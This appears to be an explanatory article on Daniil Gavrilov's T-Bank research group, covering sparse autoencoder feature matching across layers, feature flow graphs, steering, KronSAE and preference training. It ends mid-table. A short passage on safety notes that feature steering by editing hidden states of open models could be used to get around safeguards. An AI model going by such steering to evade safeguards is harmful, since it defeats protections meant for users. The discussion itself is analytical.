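# Daniil Gavrilov's research at T-Bank on sparse autoencoder features and language model alignment

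## Who is Daniil Gavrilov, and what does his group study?

Daniil Gavrilov is a machine learning researcher at T-Bank AI Research, a laboratory run by the Russian bank T-Bank (formerly Tinkoff). He works with a fairly stable set of co-authors on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Two lines of their work relate to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the first, the group looks for recognisable concepts in the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and follows them through the stages of the computation. In the second, it studies how developers train models on judgements about which of two answers is better.

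### Career and position

Gavrilov's earliest entry in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Daniil Gavrilov*) is *Self-Attentive Model for Headline Generation* (2019), written with Pavel Kalaidin and Valentin Malykh. It used a network design called the Universal Transformer to write news headlines, and beat the best earlier result on an archive of New York Times articles. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) addressed a common fault of language models, which is that they repeat themselves. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces something, receives a score for it and shifts towards whatever scored well. Combining this with an older technique that penalises unwanted words directly reduced repetition further and left the model's general quality intact. The approach anticipates the later alignment papers, because the model learns from a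 score on its own output as well as from text to imitate.

Nikita Balagansky first co-authored a paper with Gavrilov in 2022 and has been his most frequent co-author since, appearing on 16 of the 23 preprints that dblp listed for Gavrilov by February 2026. Daniil Laptev and Yaroslav Aksenov appear mostly on the papers about concepts inside models, while Alexey Gorbatovski and Boris Shaposhnikov appear regularly on those about preference training. The recent papers list the affiliation as T-Tech, another name for the same business; T-Technology Group's research site carries T-Bank's copyright notice. Gavrilov's profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Daniil Gavrilov*, lists him as a member of both T-Bank-AI and T-Tech and includes papers up to March 2026.

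Gavrilov's exact rank is less clear than the affiliation. T-Bank (2024) announced in July that Gavrilov would head Omut AI, a joint laboratory of T-Bank AI Research and Central University, a Russian university that T-Bank and other large companies helped to set up. That title does not cover all of T-Bank AI Research, and teams inside the laboratory have their own heads. T-Bank (2025) named Balagansky as head of the LLM (large language model) Foundations group, and a second release the same month named Shaposhnikov as head of the AI Alignment group (T-Bank, 2025). The author lists suggest that Gavrilov has a senior role across both groups. Gavrilov is listed last on 12 of the 14 preprints from 2024 and 2025, and in machine learning the last place usually goes to the person who supervised the work.

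Omut AI's programme overlaps heavily with the group's papers. According to T-Bank, the alignment strand would combine language processing and reinforcement learning to keep AI behaviour predictable, under human control and in line with people's needs and values. A second strand looks for more efficient language model designs and ways to improve the models' reasoning, and a third covers models that work with sound and images as well as text. Students at the university can join the projects, and some may later move to T-Bank AI Research. T-Technologies similarly says that its Foundational AI Research team has long concentrated on language models, including their alignment and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its output).

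### Layers, hidden states and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It processes the tokens through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. At any point in the stack, the model represents each token by a vector of numbers called a hidden state. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that the group has often used, has 26 layers, and the hidden state that passes between them has 2,304 numbers.

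Each layer contains two modules. The attention module brings in information from other tokens, so the hidden state for "bank" can reflect a river or a loan mentioned earlier in the sentence. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Each module computes its output from the current hidden state and adds that output to the state instead of overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream. A concept that an early layer adds to the residual stream can therefore survive to the last layer, unless a later module cancels or changes it.

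Researchers in this field work on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in a model's hidden state, which here is a vector of 2,304 numbers. Pointing strongly in one direction might mean that the text concerns quantum physics, and in another that the current word starts with a certain letter. Such a direction is called a feature. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) states this idea as a hypothesis and distinguishes a strong version, in which models represent concepts only in this way, from a weak version, in which they mostly do. Under either version, a model seems to have far more concepts than it has numbers in its hidden state, so features must overlap by sharing the same numbers. This works because only a small fraction of features are active at once. Because of the overlap, a researcher who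 looks at any single number will usually learn very little.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small separate networks used to undo this overlap. An SAE rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is, which is zero for nearly all of them. Its second half, the decoder, stores one vector per feature, called the decoder column. It multiplies each active feature's column by that feature's strength and adds up the results. The SAE is trained to match the original hidden state closely while using few features, and there is a trade-off between the two. The SAEs that Laptev and colleagues used for Gemma have dictionaries of about 16,000 features, or about seven for every number in the hidden state.

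SAEs have two limits that affect everything the group builds on them. Their reconstruction is approximate, so the dictionary never captures all of the hidden state. Training also doesn't label the features. For example, the feature that Laptev and colleagues use for quantum physics got its label, "references to quantum concepts and theories", afterwards from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. Such a label is a guess about what the feature responds to. It may be a good one, but the mathematics of the SAE does not depend on it or test it.

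An SAE also describes only the point in the model where researchers trained it. The SAEs for two neighbouring layers have separate dictionaries, and feature number 500 in one has no particular relation to number 500 in the other. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2025) introduced SAE Match, the group's best-known interpretability method, which pairs up features from the two dictionaries. The paper's conference poster shows a feature labelled "phrases related to numerical values or metrics" alongside one labelled "numerical data and statistical information".

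In T-Bank's announcement of SAE Match, Balagansky gave a practical reason for wanting this. If an AI assistant that children talk to starts giving false or rude replies, Balagansky argued, developers find the problem hard to correct because existing methods do not show clearly where in the model it arose. If developers could locate the responsible features, they might strengthen or weaken them while the model runs, without retraining it. Researchers call this steering. The group has had to test separately whether the features can be found and whether steering works well enough to be useful.

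### Training on preference pairs

The second line of work starts from the problem that a model trained only to continue text does not reliably give helpful answers to questions. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. But someone has to write those examples, and for many qualities people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. For example, most readers can say which of two summaries of a report is clearer, even if they could not have written either.

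A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which was preferred. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely and the other kind less likely. One established method is to train a second model to predict people's preferences and use its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. Direct alignment algorithms, the main subject of the group's alignment work, skip both steps and train the language model directly on the pairs.

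In either case the model can change too much. Developers therefore compare it throughout training with a reference model, usually a copy from before preference training began, and discourage large departures from it. The reference model roughly makes up for information missing from the preference pairs, since a pair can show which answer is better but not everything that made both acceptable. If training goes too far, answer quality falls, an effect known as overoptimisation. T-Bank gives the example of a model that learns to be polite and ends up producing polite words with no content. The group's Trust Region methods, including a version of the widely used algorithm DPO (direct preference optimisation), update the reference model during training instead of keeping it fixed.

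### The group's wider work

Much of the group's other research is about how little computation, or how small a change to an existing model, is enough to get a given result. *PALBERT* (2022), by Balagansky and Gavrilov, concerns the number of steps a model takes. ALBERT, the model they adapted, applies the same layer a fixed number of times, whether the input is easy or hard. They built on PonderNet, an earlier method by Banino and colleagues in which the network also learns the probability of stopping after each step. Training rewards correct answers at each possible stopping point in proportion to the probability of stopping there, and a penalty keeps the distribution of stopping points close to one chosen in advance.

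Two papers deal with parameter-efficient tuning, which adapts a large model to a task by training a small number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In *Ahead-of-Time P-Tuning* (2023), Gavrilov and Balagansky compared their own method with earlier ones on standard tests of language understanding. In one set of results, fine-tuning the whole model averaged 88.8 points, the existing method P-Tuning v2 averaged 87.8, and its predecessor P-Tuning v1 averaged 71.0. Since P-Tuning v2 was only one point behind full fine-tuning, the number of trained parameters is a more interesting comparison than accuracy. The paper charts results for P-Tuning v2 and the new method at different parameter counts.

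In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze every weight of a language model and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector for each layer. On mathematical reasoning tasks, this matched the accuracy of models whose weights had all been trained with reinforcement learning. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the vectors add roughly 130,000 numbers, or about 0.0016%. Because so small an addition is unlikely to hold much new mathematics, the vectors probably bring out abilities the base model already had. The tests cover only mathematics, though, and other skills may need larger changes. The result also connects the group's two lines of research, since the vectors steer the model in directions found by training, while in the SAE work researchers choose the directions themselves.

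Other papers redesign the model. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention avoids the full set of comparisons, so its computation grows only in proportion to length, but such models have tended to be worse at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone. Researchers at Stanford had narrowed the gap with a model called Based, which scores how closely tokens match using a fixed formula, or kernel, that approximates the one in standard attention. In *Linear Transformers with Learnable Kernel Functions are Better In-Context Models*, Aksenov, Balagansky and colleagues (2024) added learnable parameters to the kernel. Their version did better at predicting ordinary text and on a test of recalling which items appeared together earlier in the text. In an August release,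 T-Bank (2024) reported an average improvement of 10% in grasping connections within a text. Aksenov said in the release that transformers are too slow and that linear models still fall short of them in quality, which is why the release expects the two to be combined in hybrid designs.

LIMe, short for Layer-Integrated Memory, adds a router to a transformer, a small module that selects which earlier layers' representations each layer reuses. In an ordinary transformer, a layer receives only the latest hidden states, which can become so similar from layer to layer that the model loses distinctions between tokens. The technology news site CNews (2026), in *Исследователи лаборатории научных исследований «Т-Технологий» разработали методы для сокращения вычислений*, reported that LIMe reduces the computing power needed by 15% and that KronSAE, a more efficient kind of SAE from the same laboratory,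 cuts the operations needed to extract features by more than 40%. Both numbers come from T-Bank's representatives. CNews presented the methods as new in October 2026, but the preprints date from the first half of 2025.

The group has also worked on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token after another. Balagansky and Gavrilov wrote *Democratized Diffusion Language Model* in 2023, and in 2025 both joined a larger team on *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion*. Another 2025 paper, by George Bredis, Gavrilov and three others, uses reinforcement learning in synthetic worlds to train models that handle both images and text for real-world tasks.

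### Statements on safety and openness

When T-Bank announced Omut AI, Gavrilov said that the largest AI laboratories face open questions about the safe use of models, their ability to adapt to arbitrary tasks, and smooth interaction between people and AI. Gavrilov added that Russia needs its own fundamental research, both to set technological trends internationally and to build advanced systems for the country's needs. In these remarks, Gavrilov presented safety as one of several research problems and did not discuss regulation or catastrophic risk.

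Laptev, Gavrilov and two co-authors give a fuller position in the impact statement of their feature flow paper. They write that control over features could let developers steer models away from harmful or biased output. They accept that others could use similar techniques to get around safeguards, but favour "continued research and open discussion" over a halt to such work, arguing that a deeper shared understanding better equips people to develop norms, policies and technical protections.

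This argument depends on defenders gaining more from publication than attackers do, and the statement gives no reason to think they will. The danger is somewhat limited because the method works by editing hidden states, so a person who can only send prompts to a company's chatbot cannot use it. But anyone who downloads an open model can, and the group uses open models in its own experiments because their hidden states can be edited.

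## How are features found and matched across layers?

To compare features from different layers, Balagansky and colleagues work directly with the numbers stored inside each SAE. For a hidden state x, an SAE computes the feature strengths f and then a reconstruction x̂:

f = JumpReLU(Ex + u)

x̂ = Df + v

E is the encoder matrix, with one row per feature, and D is the decoder matrix, with one column per feature. The vectors u and v are constant offsets. A feature is active if its entry in Ex + u is above that feature's learned threshold, θ. JumpReLU leaves the entries of active features unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The training loss is the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty for active features. In the Gemma 2 2B SAEs that the group used, the average number of active features per token ranges from 59 to 141, depending on the layer.

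Feature numbers do not carry over from one layer's SAE to the next, so researchers need another way to match features. One way is to run a lot of text through the model and record which features are active together. SAE Match compares only the SAEs' weights, so it requires no text.

### Matching as an assignment problem

SAE Match assumes that two features with the same meaning have similar weights, which is plausible for neighbouring layers because they share most of the residual stream. It pairs each feature in the first layer with exactly one in the second, choosing the pairing (a permutation of the second layer's features) with the smallest total squared distance between partners' weights.

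For two decoder columns a and b, the squared distance is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b. Reordering the features doesn't change the lengths, so minimizing the total squared distance means maximizing the sum of the dot products a·b. This is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs when the value of every pairing is known. Checking every ordering of 16,000 features is infeasible, but standard algorithms find the best one exactly.

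The full method adds up distances for the encoder, the decoder and the offsets. Between layers 19 and 20, the decoder distance alone worked about as well as all three together, but the encoder distance alone worked badly.

### Folding in the thresholds

Hidden states get longer as they pass through Gemma's layers, and the thresholds grow with them. But the decoder columns have similar lengths in every layer, so they hold a feature's direction but not its typical strength. Folding adds this information by multiplying each decoder column by its feature's threshold, θ. It also divides the matching encoder row and offset by θ and sets the threshold to 1. These changes cancel, so the SAE's output stays the same. Each folded column is then the smallest contribution its feature makes when active.

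A small example using only decoder columns shows how this can change the result. Suppose the first layer has features a1 and a2, and the second has b1 and b2. In each layer, the thresholds are 1 and 3. All the columns have length 1, so the dot product of two columns is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. The cosines are 0.6 for a1 and b1, 0.8 for a1 and b2, 0.8 for a2 and b1, and 0.7 for a2 and b2.

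| Pairing | Total without folding | Total with folding |
|---|---|---|
| Order kept (a1–b1, a2–b2) | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | (1 × 1 × 0.6) + (3 × 3 × 0.7) = 6.9 |
| Swapped (a1–b2, a2–b1) | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | (1 × 3 × 0.8) + (3 × 1 × 0.8) = 4.8 |

The swap has the higher total without folding, but keeping the order is better with folding, because each cosine then counts in proportion to both thresholds. The swap pairs columns of length 1 with columns of length 3, and such a pair has a squared distance of at least 4 even if both point in the same direction. Folded matching therefore assumes that a concept keeps roughly the same strength and direction from one layer to the next.

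Balagansky and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that folding helps. First, folded matching gives a lower squared error than unfolded matching. This result was almost guaranteed, because they measured the error on the folded weights, which is the quantity that folded matching minimises. The other two kinds are more informative. With folding, a language model rated the descriptions of matched features as more similar, and matched features were more likely to be active together on real text.

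### Composing permutations

Applying the permutation from layer A to layer B, then the one from B to C, gives an approximate match from A to C. Repeating this through the model produces a path for each feature, for example from layer 10 to layer 25. Mistakes build up with each step. If each step paired 90% of features correctly, and the mistakes were independent, only about 59% of five-step paths would have no mistakes.

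The group started from layers 10, 12 and 20 and compared composed permutations with ones it computed directly between the starting and target layers. Composition worked adequately for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but its results diverged from direct matching as the layers got farther apart. Even with direct matching, similarity declined with distance, though it remained substantial for about five layers.

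### How good are the matches?

In the main test of whether matched features share a meaning, GPT-4o mini read their Neuronpedia descriptions, which GPT-4o had written, and rated each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. Each experiment used about 1,600 of these ratings, covering 100 feature paths over 16 layers. Almost no pairs in the early layers were rated the same, and the number began to rise only after layer 10.

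Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame uneven sparsity for the poor results in early layers. The SAEs for layers 2, 3 and 4 have on average 141, 59 and 125 active features, so one-to-one matches between their dictionaries are bound to be rough. When the group substituted SAEs with more similar averages, the matched features reconstructed the hidden states better. But the original SAEs for layers 5 to 9 already have very similar averages, between 68 and 73, so sparsity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The paper also suggests that early-layer features may each respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to describe in a phrase.

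The judge's verdicts depend on the quality of the descriptions, since it was given neither the features' weights nor the text that activates them. Its instructions were also fairly lenient. One example of a top rating paired "words related to data labeling and classification" with "various types of labels or identifiers used in a structured format". But the judge did not approve every pair, since it gave almost no "same" verdicts in early layers.

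A second test measured how well the matched features could replace a layer of the model. The group computed the features at one layer, reordered them with the permutation, and used the next layer's decoder to estimate the next hidden state. The model then continued from that estimate, skipping the layer in between. From layer 10 onwards, this worsened its next-word predictions only slightly. The group took this as a sign that matched features have the same meaning.

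The test needs a baseline, though, because neighbouring hidden states are so similar that even a crude copy might work. The paper's baseline passes the previous layer's SAE reconstruction to the next layer without matching. This baseline does better than folded matching in the early layers, and folded matching at most equals it in later ones. In a closer study of layers 20 and 21, matching raised the model's prediction error more than the baseline did. Skipping a layer therefore works mainly because the residual stream changes little between adjacent layers, so its success is weak evidence that the individual pairs are right.

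An appendix describes a test in which the best-matched features use the new layer's decoder and the rest keep the old one. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden states that an estimate captures, was higher when only the closest pairs used the new decoder. This is consistent with the view that a small distance means a good match. But the increase could also occur because a stricter cut-off keeps more features on the old decoder, which moves the mixture closer to the baseline.

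The paper's printed formula for explained variance divides the variance of the error by the variance of the hidden state. This gives the unexplained share, so lower would be better. The usual definition subtracts this ratio from 1, as the group does in its later KronSAE paper. The mistake is probably only in the formula, because the text treats higher values as better throughout. Among five SAEs of different sparsity at layers 20 and 21, explained variance peaked at about 70 active features. If the printed formula were right, 70 would be the worst choice instead of the best. The paper's explanation also fits 70 being the best, since too few active features lose information and more than about 100 are hard to match without errors.

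### Does every feature have one partner?

A permutation pairs every feature with exactly one other, even a feature that has just appeared and has no counterpart in the previous layer. It also cannot represent one broad feature splitting into two narrower ones. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not match this way, and the group's later flow graphs drop the one-to-one restriction.

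Another problem with comparing weights alone is that similar weights don't establish that two features do the same job. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical decoder directions and never be active on the same input. For example, one feature might respond to a concept in news stories and another to the same concept in computer code. Two features can also always be active together while their decoder directions are at right angles. The proof concerns SAEs trained at the same point in a model, where comparison ought to be easiest, and it doesn't show how often either case occurs.

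In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) object that decoder columns from different layers are trained to reconstruct different sets of hidden states, so comparing them works well only for consecutive layers. They instead describe each feature by the tokens that activate it most strongly, weighted by how active it is on each. They then take the hidden states of those tokens from a single layer, which makes features from any two layers comparable, and measure how far one feature's set of states would have to move to match the other's. They report better matches than decoder columns give, both for neighbouring layers and across many layers. However, their method requires running text through the model, which SAE Match was designed to avoid.

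### Would another SAE find the same features?

All of this assumes that the features are a fixed part of the model. A simple check is to train two SAEs on the same layer and data, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, for a module of Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of 131,000 features. Only 30% of the features were common to both. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to break up a hidden state, but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

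In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) from Gavrilov's group trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. These percentages are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the two studies differ in model, dictionary size and matching rule.

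The unstable features also mattered less. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. They tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. As a group, they occupied much the same region of the hidden state from one SAE to the next, so they were not pure noise, but each SAE divided that region differently. Features with a close match in the next layer were mostly stable, which suggests that SAE Match's best pairs are not accidents of one training run.

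In the same study, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable features largely disappeared, yet automatic descriptions of the remaining features could still score well, so a convincing description is not good evidence that a feature is real. They also tested the one-to-one restriction, and found that letting several features share a partner gave almost the same set of matched features as strict pairing. But those SAEs all came from the same layer, and features are more likely to divide or merge between layers.

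How much text an SAE sees during training also makes a difference. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, published in October, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They paired features one-to-one twice, once by encoder and once by decoder, and noted how often both methods chose the same partner. They then applied a stricter test, which also required both cosines to be at least 0.7. For one common type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

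| Training tokens | Both methods choose the same partner | Partner is also a close match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The gap between the two columns matters for SAE Match because the method always returns a partner, even when no close match exists. At 5 million tokens, two thirds of features had a partner that both methods agreed on, but almost none of these partners was a close match. In one moderately aligned pair from another SAE on the same model, the first feature responded to medical terms such as cancer and the second to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues also found that SAEs came close to the reference in reconstruction with far less data than they needed to come close in their features, so an SAE can reconstruct well without having reproducible features.

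Closely matched features may still have different effects. In an experiment on DINOv2, an image model, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that 208 of 512 strongly matched pairs failed a test of whether the two features have the same effect. None of 4,608 randomly reassigned pairs passed, so a strong match is still evidence of a shared effect. It is still unknown how well this result applies to language models or to features from different layers.

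### KronSAE: a cheaper encoder

These checks take a lot of compute. Following features through Gemma 2 2B requires an SAE for each of its 26 layers, and measuring stability took 96 SAEs for a single layer. Much of the compute used to run an SAE goes to the encoder, which has to calculate a value for every feature in the dictionary to determine which few are active. The decoder uses only the active features, so it needs less compute.

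Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) instead build features from reusable parts in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*. Their method, KronSAE, divides the encoder into h groups called heads. Each head computes m "base" values and n "extension" values, and each pairing of a base value with an extension value makes one feature. The dictionary therefore has h × m × n features, but the encoder computes only h × (m + n) values from the hidden state. A feature's strength is the square root of the product of its two values if both are positive, and zero otherwise. Only the strongest few features then remain active, as in an ordinary SAE of this type.

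If m and n are both 4, for example, 1,024 heads produce 16,384 features from 8,192 computed values. For a hidden state of 2,304 numbers, this cuts the encoder's main multiplication from about 37.7 million steps to 18.9 million. The decoder still stores a separate column for each feature, so it doesn't shrink.

A base and an extension combine rather like a logical "and". In one head, a base value responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas. Combining it with an extension for geographical terms gave a feature for regions, and combining it with an extension for spiritual concepts gave a feature for spirituality and consciousness. Other combinations are harder to explain. The same base with an extension for names and abbreviations gave a feature for steroids and hormones, which one would not expect from the description of either part.

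Kurochkin and colleagues report that KronSAE cuts the encoder's computation by more than 40% and lowers explained variance by less than 1%. Automatic interpretability scores also improved, and broad features were less likely to stay inactive in cases that a narrower feature had taken over. CNews described KronSAE and LIMe as reducing an AI model's computation during training "without loss of quality". This slightly overstates KronSAE's results, since there is a small but measurable loss of quality. KronSAE also reduces computation in the SAE that researchers use to study a language model, not in training the language model itself.

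KronSAE matches an ordinary SAE's quality most consistently when m is 1, but by the formula above this setting saves nothing, since the encoder then computes h more values than there are features. The loss in quality also depends on the activation rule. When the SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, KronSAE reached an explained variance of 0.853 with 64 active features, against 0.852 for the ordinary version. With JumpReLU, KronSAE reached 0.828, against 0.844 for the ordinary version. This is a drawback for the group's own tools, because SAE Match defines folding using the JumpReLU thresholds. The tests cover models of up to about 2 billion parameters.

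### Adding a new domain to an existing SAE

An SAE can also miss features that were rare in its training text. Retraining it on specialist text takes a lot of compute and may damage the features it already has. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) leave the original SAE unchanged and train a small second one to predict its error. The second SAE receives the same hidden state x, and its target is x − x̂, where x̂ is the original SAE's reconstruction. In use, the method adds the two SAEs' outputs.

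The second SAE had 1,024 features, with about five active at a time, and was trained on a billion tokens from each domain. For the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, explained variance rose from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry texts and from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian. With a publicly available SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, which already handled Russian better, it rose only from 0.657 to 0.713 on Russian. Results on general text changed by less than 1%. Some of the improvement on specialist text may come from having about five more active features, since the original SAE was tested without a matching increase.

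The comparison with other ways of adapting the Qwen SAE, here for debates at the United Nations, is closer:

| Method | Explained variance, general text | Explained variance, UN debates | Active features, UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.719 | 0.695 | 56 |
| Second SAE trained on errors | 0.719 | 0.774 | 61 |
| New features added to the old SAE, random start | 0.716 | 0.774 | 64 |
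| Retraining the whole SAE | 0.515 | 0.850 | 50 |

Retraining gave the best result on the debates but ruined the SAE for general text. Adding new features to the old dictionary matched boosting on the debates, but used slightly more active features and scored slightly lower on general text. Boosting's clearer advantage is that it is modular. With the chemistry, Russian and UN additions all switched on, explained variance was still 0.770 on the debates and 0.715 on general text. These scores measure reconstruction, so they do not show whether the 1,024 new features stand for recognisable ideas in chemistry or diplomacy, or whether a second training run would find the same ones.

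## Where does a feature come from, and does knowing help to steer a model?

SAE Match pairs features in the residual streams of two layers, but a match doesn't show which module added a feature. To identify the module, *Analyze Feature Flow*, which Laptev and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, also compares features with the outputs of the attention and MLP modules. It then uses the links between features to decide what to change when steering a model.

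### Four possible origins

The method starts with one feature in the residual stream at the end of a layer. It compares the feature's decoder column with every column of three other SAEs, trained on the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's attention output and its MLP output. It keeps the highest cosine similarity from each SAE, and the three numbers together suggest an origin:

| Similarity to previous residual stream | Similarity to module outputs | Suggested origin |
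|---|---|---|
| High | Low for both | The feature carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High for at least one | A module processed an existing feature |
| Low | High for at least one | A module created the feature |
| Low | Low for both | Unexplained |

What counts as "high" varies by layer. Unlike SAE Match, the method allows several features to share a predecessor. Laptev and colleagues tested both approaches on layers 14 and 15, and this simpler matching gave higher explained variance than the permutations. Folding barely changed the quality of the permutations in most variants, but it helped convert feature strengths from one layer's scale to the next.

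The comparison only works if all the SAEs work in the same vector space. Google's public SAEs for Gemma's attention modules use vectors of 2,048 numbers, while the residual stream uses vectors of 2,304, so the group had to train its own attention SAEs for every layer.

### A flow graph for particle physics

Repeating the backward step from layer to layer produces a flow graph, which links a feature to its likely predecessors throughout the model. The paper's main example starts from feature 14548 in the residual stream of layer 24, written 24/res/14548. These are some of the features on its path, with shortened Neuronpedia descriptions:

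| Feature | Description |
|---|---|
| 0/res/14403 | Neglect or care in family relationships |
| 4/res/11935 | Particle physics and interactions |
| 6/res/2452 | Dark matter detection and experiments |
| 7/res/16335 | Particle physics measurements |
| 11/res/7614 | Particle physics, especially W and Z bosons |
| 17/res/8130 | Gauge bosons and their interactions |
| 24/res/14548 | Particle physics and Standard Model parameters |

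At layer 7, the feature has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature about datasets and classification, but only 0.3 to the dark matter feature in layer 6. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the MLP added the idea of measurement to an existing physics theme. At layer 17, the similarity is 0.79 to an MLP feature about gauge theories and 0.48 to the previous residual feature. After that, the descriptions become more theoretical.

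The interpretation of layer 7 is doubtful. The paper treats a high MLP score with a low residual score as the sign of a new feature, yet it calls this one processed. Its later steering experiment cuts flow graphs wherever the residual similarity falls below 0.5, and that rule would trace this path back only to layer 17. The layer 0 feature about families is probably a poor match, since this method, like SAE Match, always returns some feature.

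### Which predecessors are active at the same time?

To check whether features with similar directions are active together, Laptev and colleagues took 250 samples from each of four datasets: general web text, short synthetic stories, mathematical text and Python code. They picked five random tokens from each sample, 5,000 in total. For every feature active on those tokens, they recorded which of its three best matches were also active. This gave eight groups, including one for features with no active match.

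The groups had visibly different similarity scores. For example, features whose MLP match alone was active tended to have high MLP similarity and low residual similarity. When the researchers compared this group with features whose MLP and attention matches were both active, attention similarity differed significantly in every test, MLP similarity in 72% of tests and residual similarity in 67%. Cosine similarity is therefore informative about which features are active together, but a difference between groups doesn't mean it can identify the origin of each feature.

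The proportions changed across three ranges of layers. In layers 0 to 5, many features had no clear origin. Layers 6 to 15 were more stable, and from layer 16 onwards a growing share of features carried over from the previous layer. The share of features whose only active match was in the MLP fell after layer 18, which suggests that the last layers create fewer new features. SAEs for a Llama model showed a similar pattern, with ranges of layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31.

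Features with no active match formed the largest group overall, which the researchers attribute to sporadic activity or matching errors. Attention matches were rare in Gemma but common in Llama, so the researchers suspect that their own attention SAEs were poorly trained. A feature could also move between groups from one token to another, so a flow graph shows possible origins, and the actual one may depend on the text.

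### Does removing a predecessor switch a feature off?

Features can be active together without one causing the other, so the group also removed predecessors to test for causation. The test covered 13,106 features, drawn from five tokens in each of 35 web texts, with up to 25 active features per token at each of layers 6, 12 and 18. To remove a predecessor, the researchers multiplied its decoder column by its current strength and subtracted the result from the hidden state. They then ran the rest of the layer and checked whether the target feature was still active.

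Removing the closest match switched the target off much more often than removing a random choice from the five closest. This control is demanding because the random choice is the closest match one time in five. Removing a predecessor also weakened the target more if no other predecessor was active. When several were active, switching the target off usually required removing all of them. Some targets stayed on even then, so they must have had causes that the method missed.

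Part of the success probably comes from the test's design. An SAE's encoder tends to respond to directions close to the feature's decoder column, so subtracting a nearly parallel vector will usually weaken the feature. The experiment supports the claim that a direction passes from one point to the next, but it is weaker evidence about the computation that produced that direction.

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, first looking for causal links and then checking whether cosine similarity would have found them. In the small model Pythia-160M, they searched for cases where a residual feature and an MLP feature together predicted a target feature at the end of the layer. In 38,125 cases, removing the MLP feature changed the target by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of these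 cases, neither earlier feature had a similarity of 0.7 or more to the target, and in 62.1% neither reached 0.4.

The result for Gemma 3 4B was milder. Among 12,139 strong effects, 53.6% had both similarities below 0.7 and 18.9% had both below 0.4, but this test covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates. In Pythia, when an MLP feature was highly similar to its target, it had a strong effect in 70.2% of cases. Flow graphs use the closest match and thresholds that vary by layer, so these figures are not their error rates. They still suggest that high similarity is decent evidence of a direct contribution, while low similarity is of little use in judging whether a link exists.

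One reason is that an MLP is nonlinear, so a residual feature can determine which MLP features become active without pointing in the same direction as those features. Suvorikova and colleagues point out that later parts of a model can also change the angle between two directions.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

Other methods build links between features into the training. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the MLP does. Researchers can link features in two transcoders by comparing a decoder column in one with an encoder row in the other, then multiplying the result by the first feature's activation, so the link's strength depends on the text. *fmxcoders* (2026) describes a crosscoder as learning one shared set of features that reconstructs several layers. Each feature keeps the same number across those layers,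 so researchers don't have to match features afterwards. Both approaches require new training, whereas flow graphs can use existing SAEs.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compared several of these methods with their own, S2S, which trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's. They measured how much of a feature's total link weight went to its five strongest links in the next layer. They also used the features to make text more positive or negative, adjusting each method to change the model's output probabilities by the same amount. The results for GPT-2 Small were:

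| Method | Weight in the five strongest links | Shift in probability of positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 20.6% | 12.4 points |
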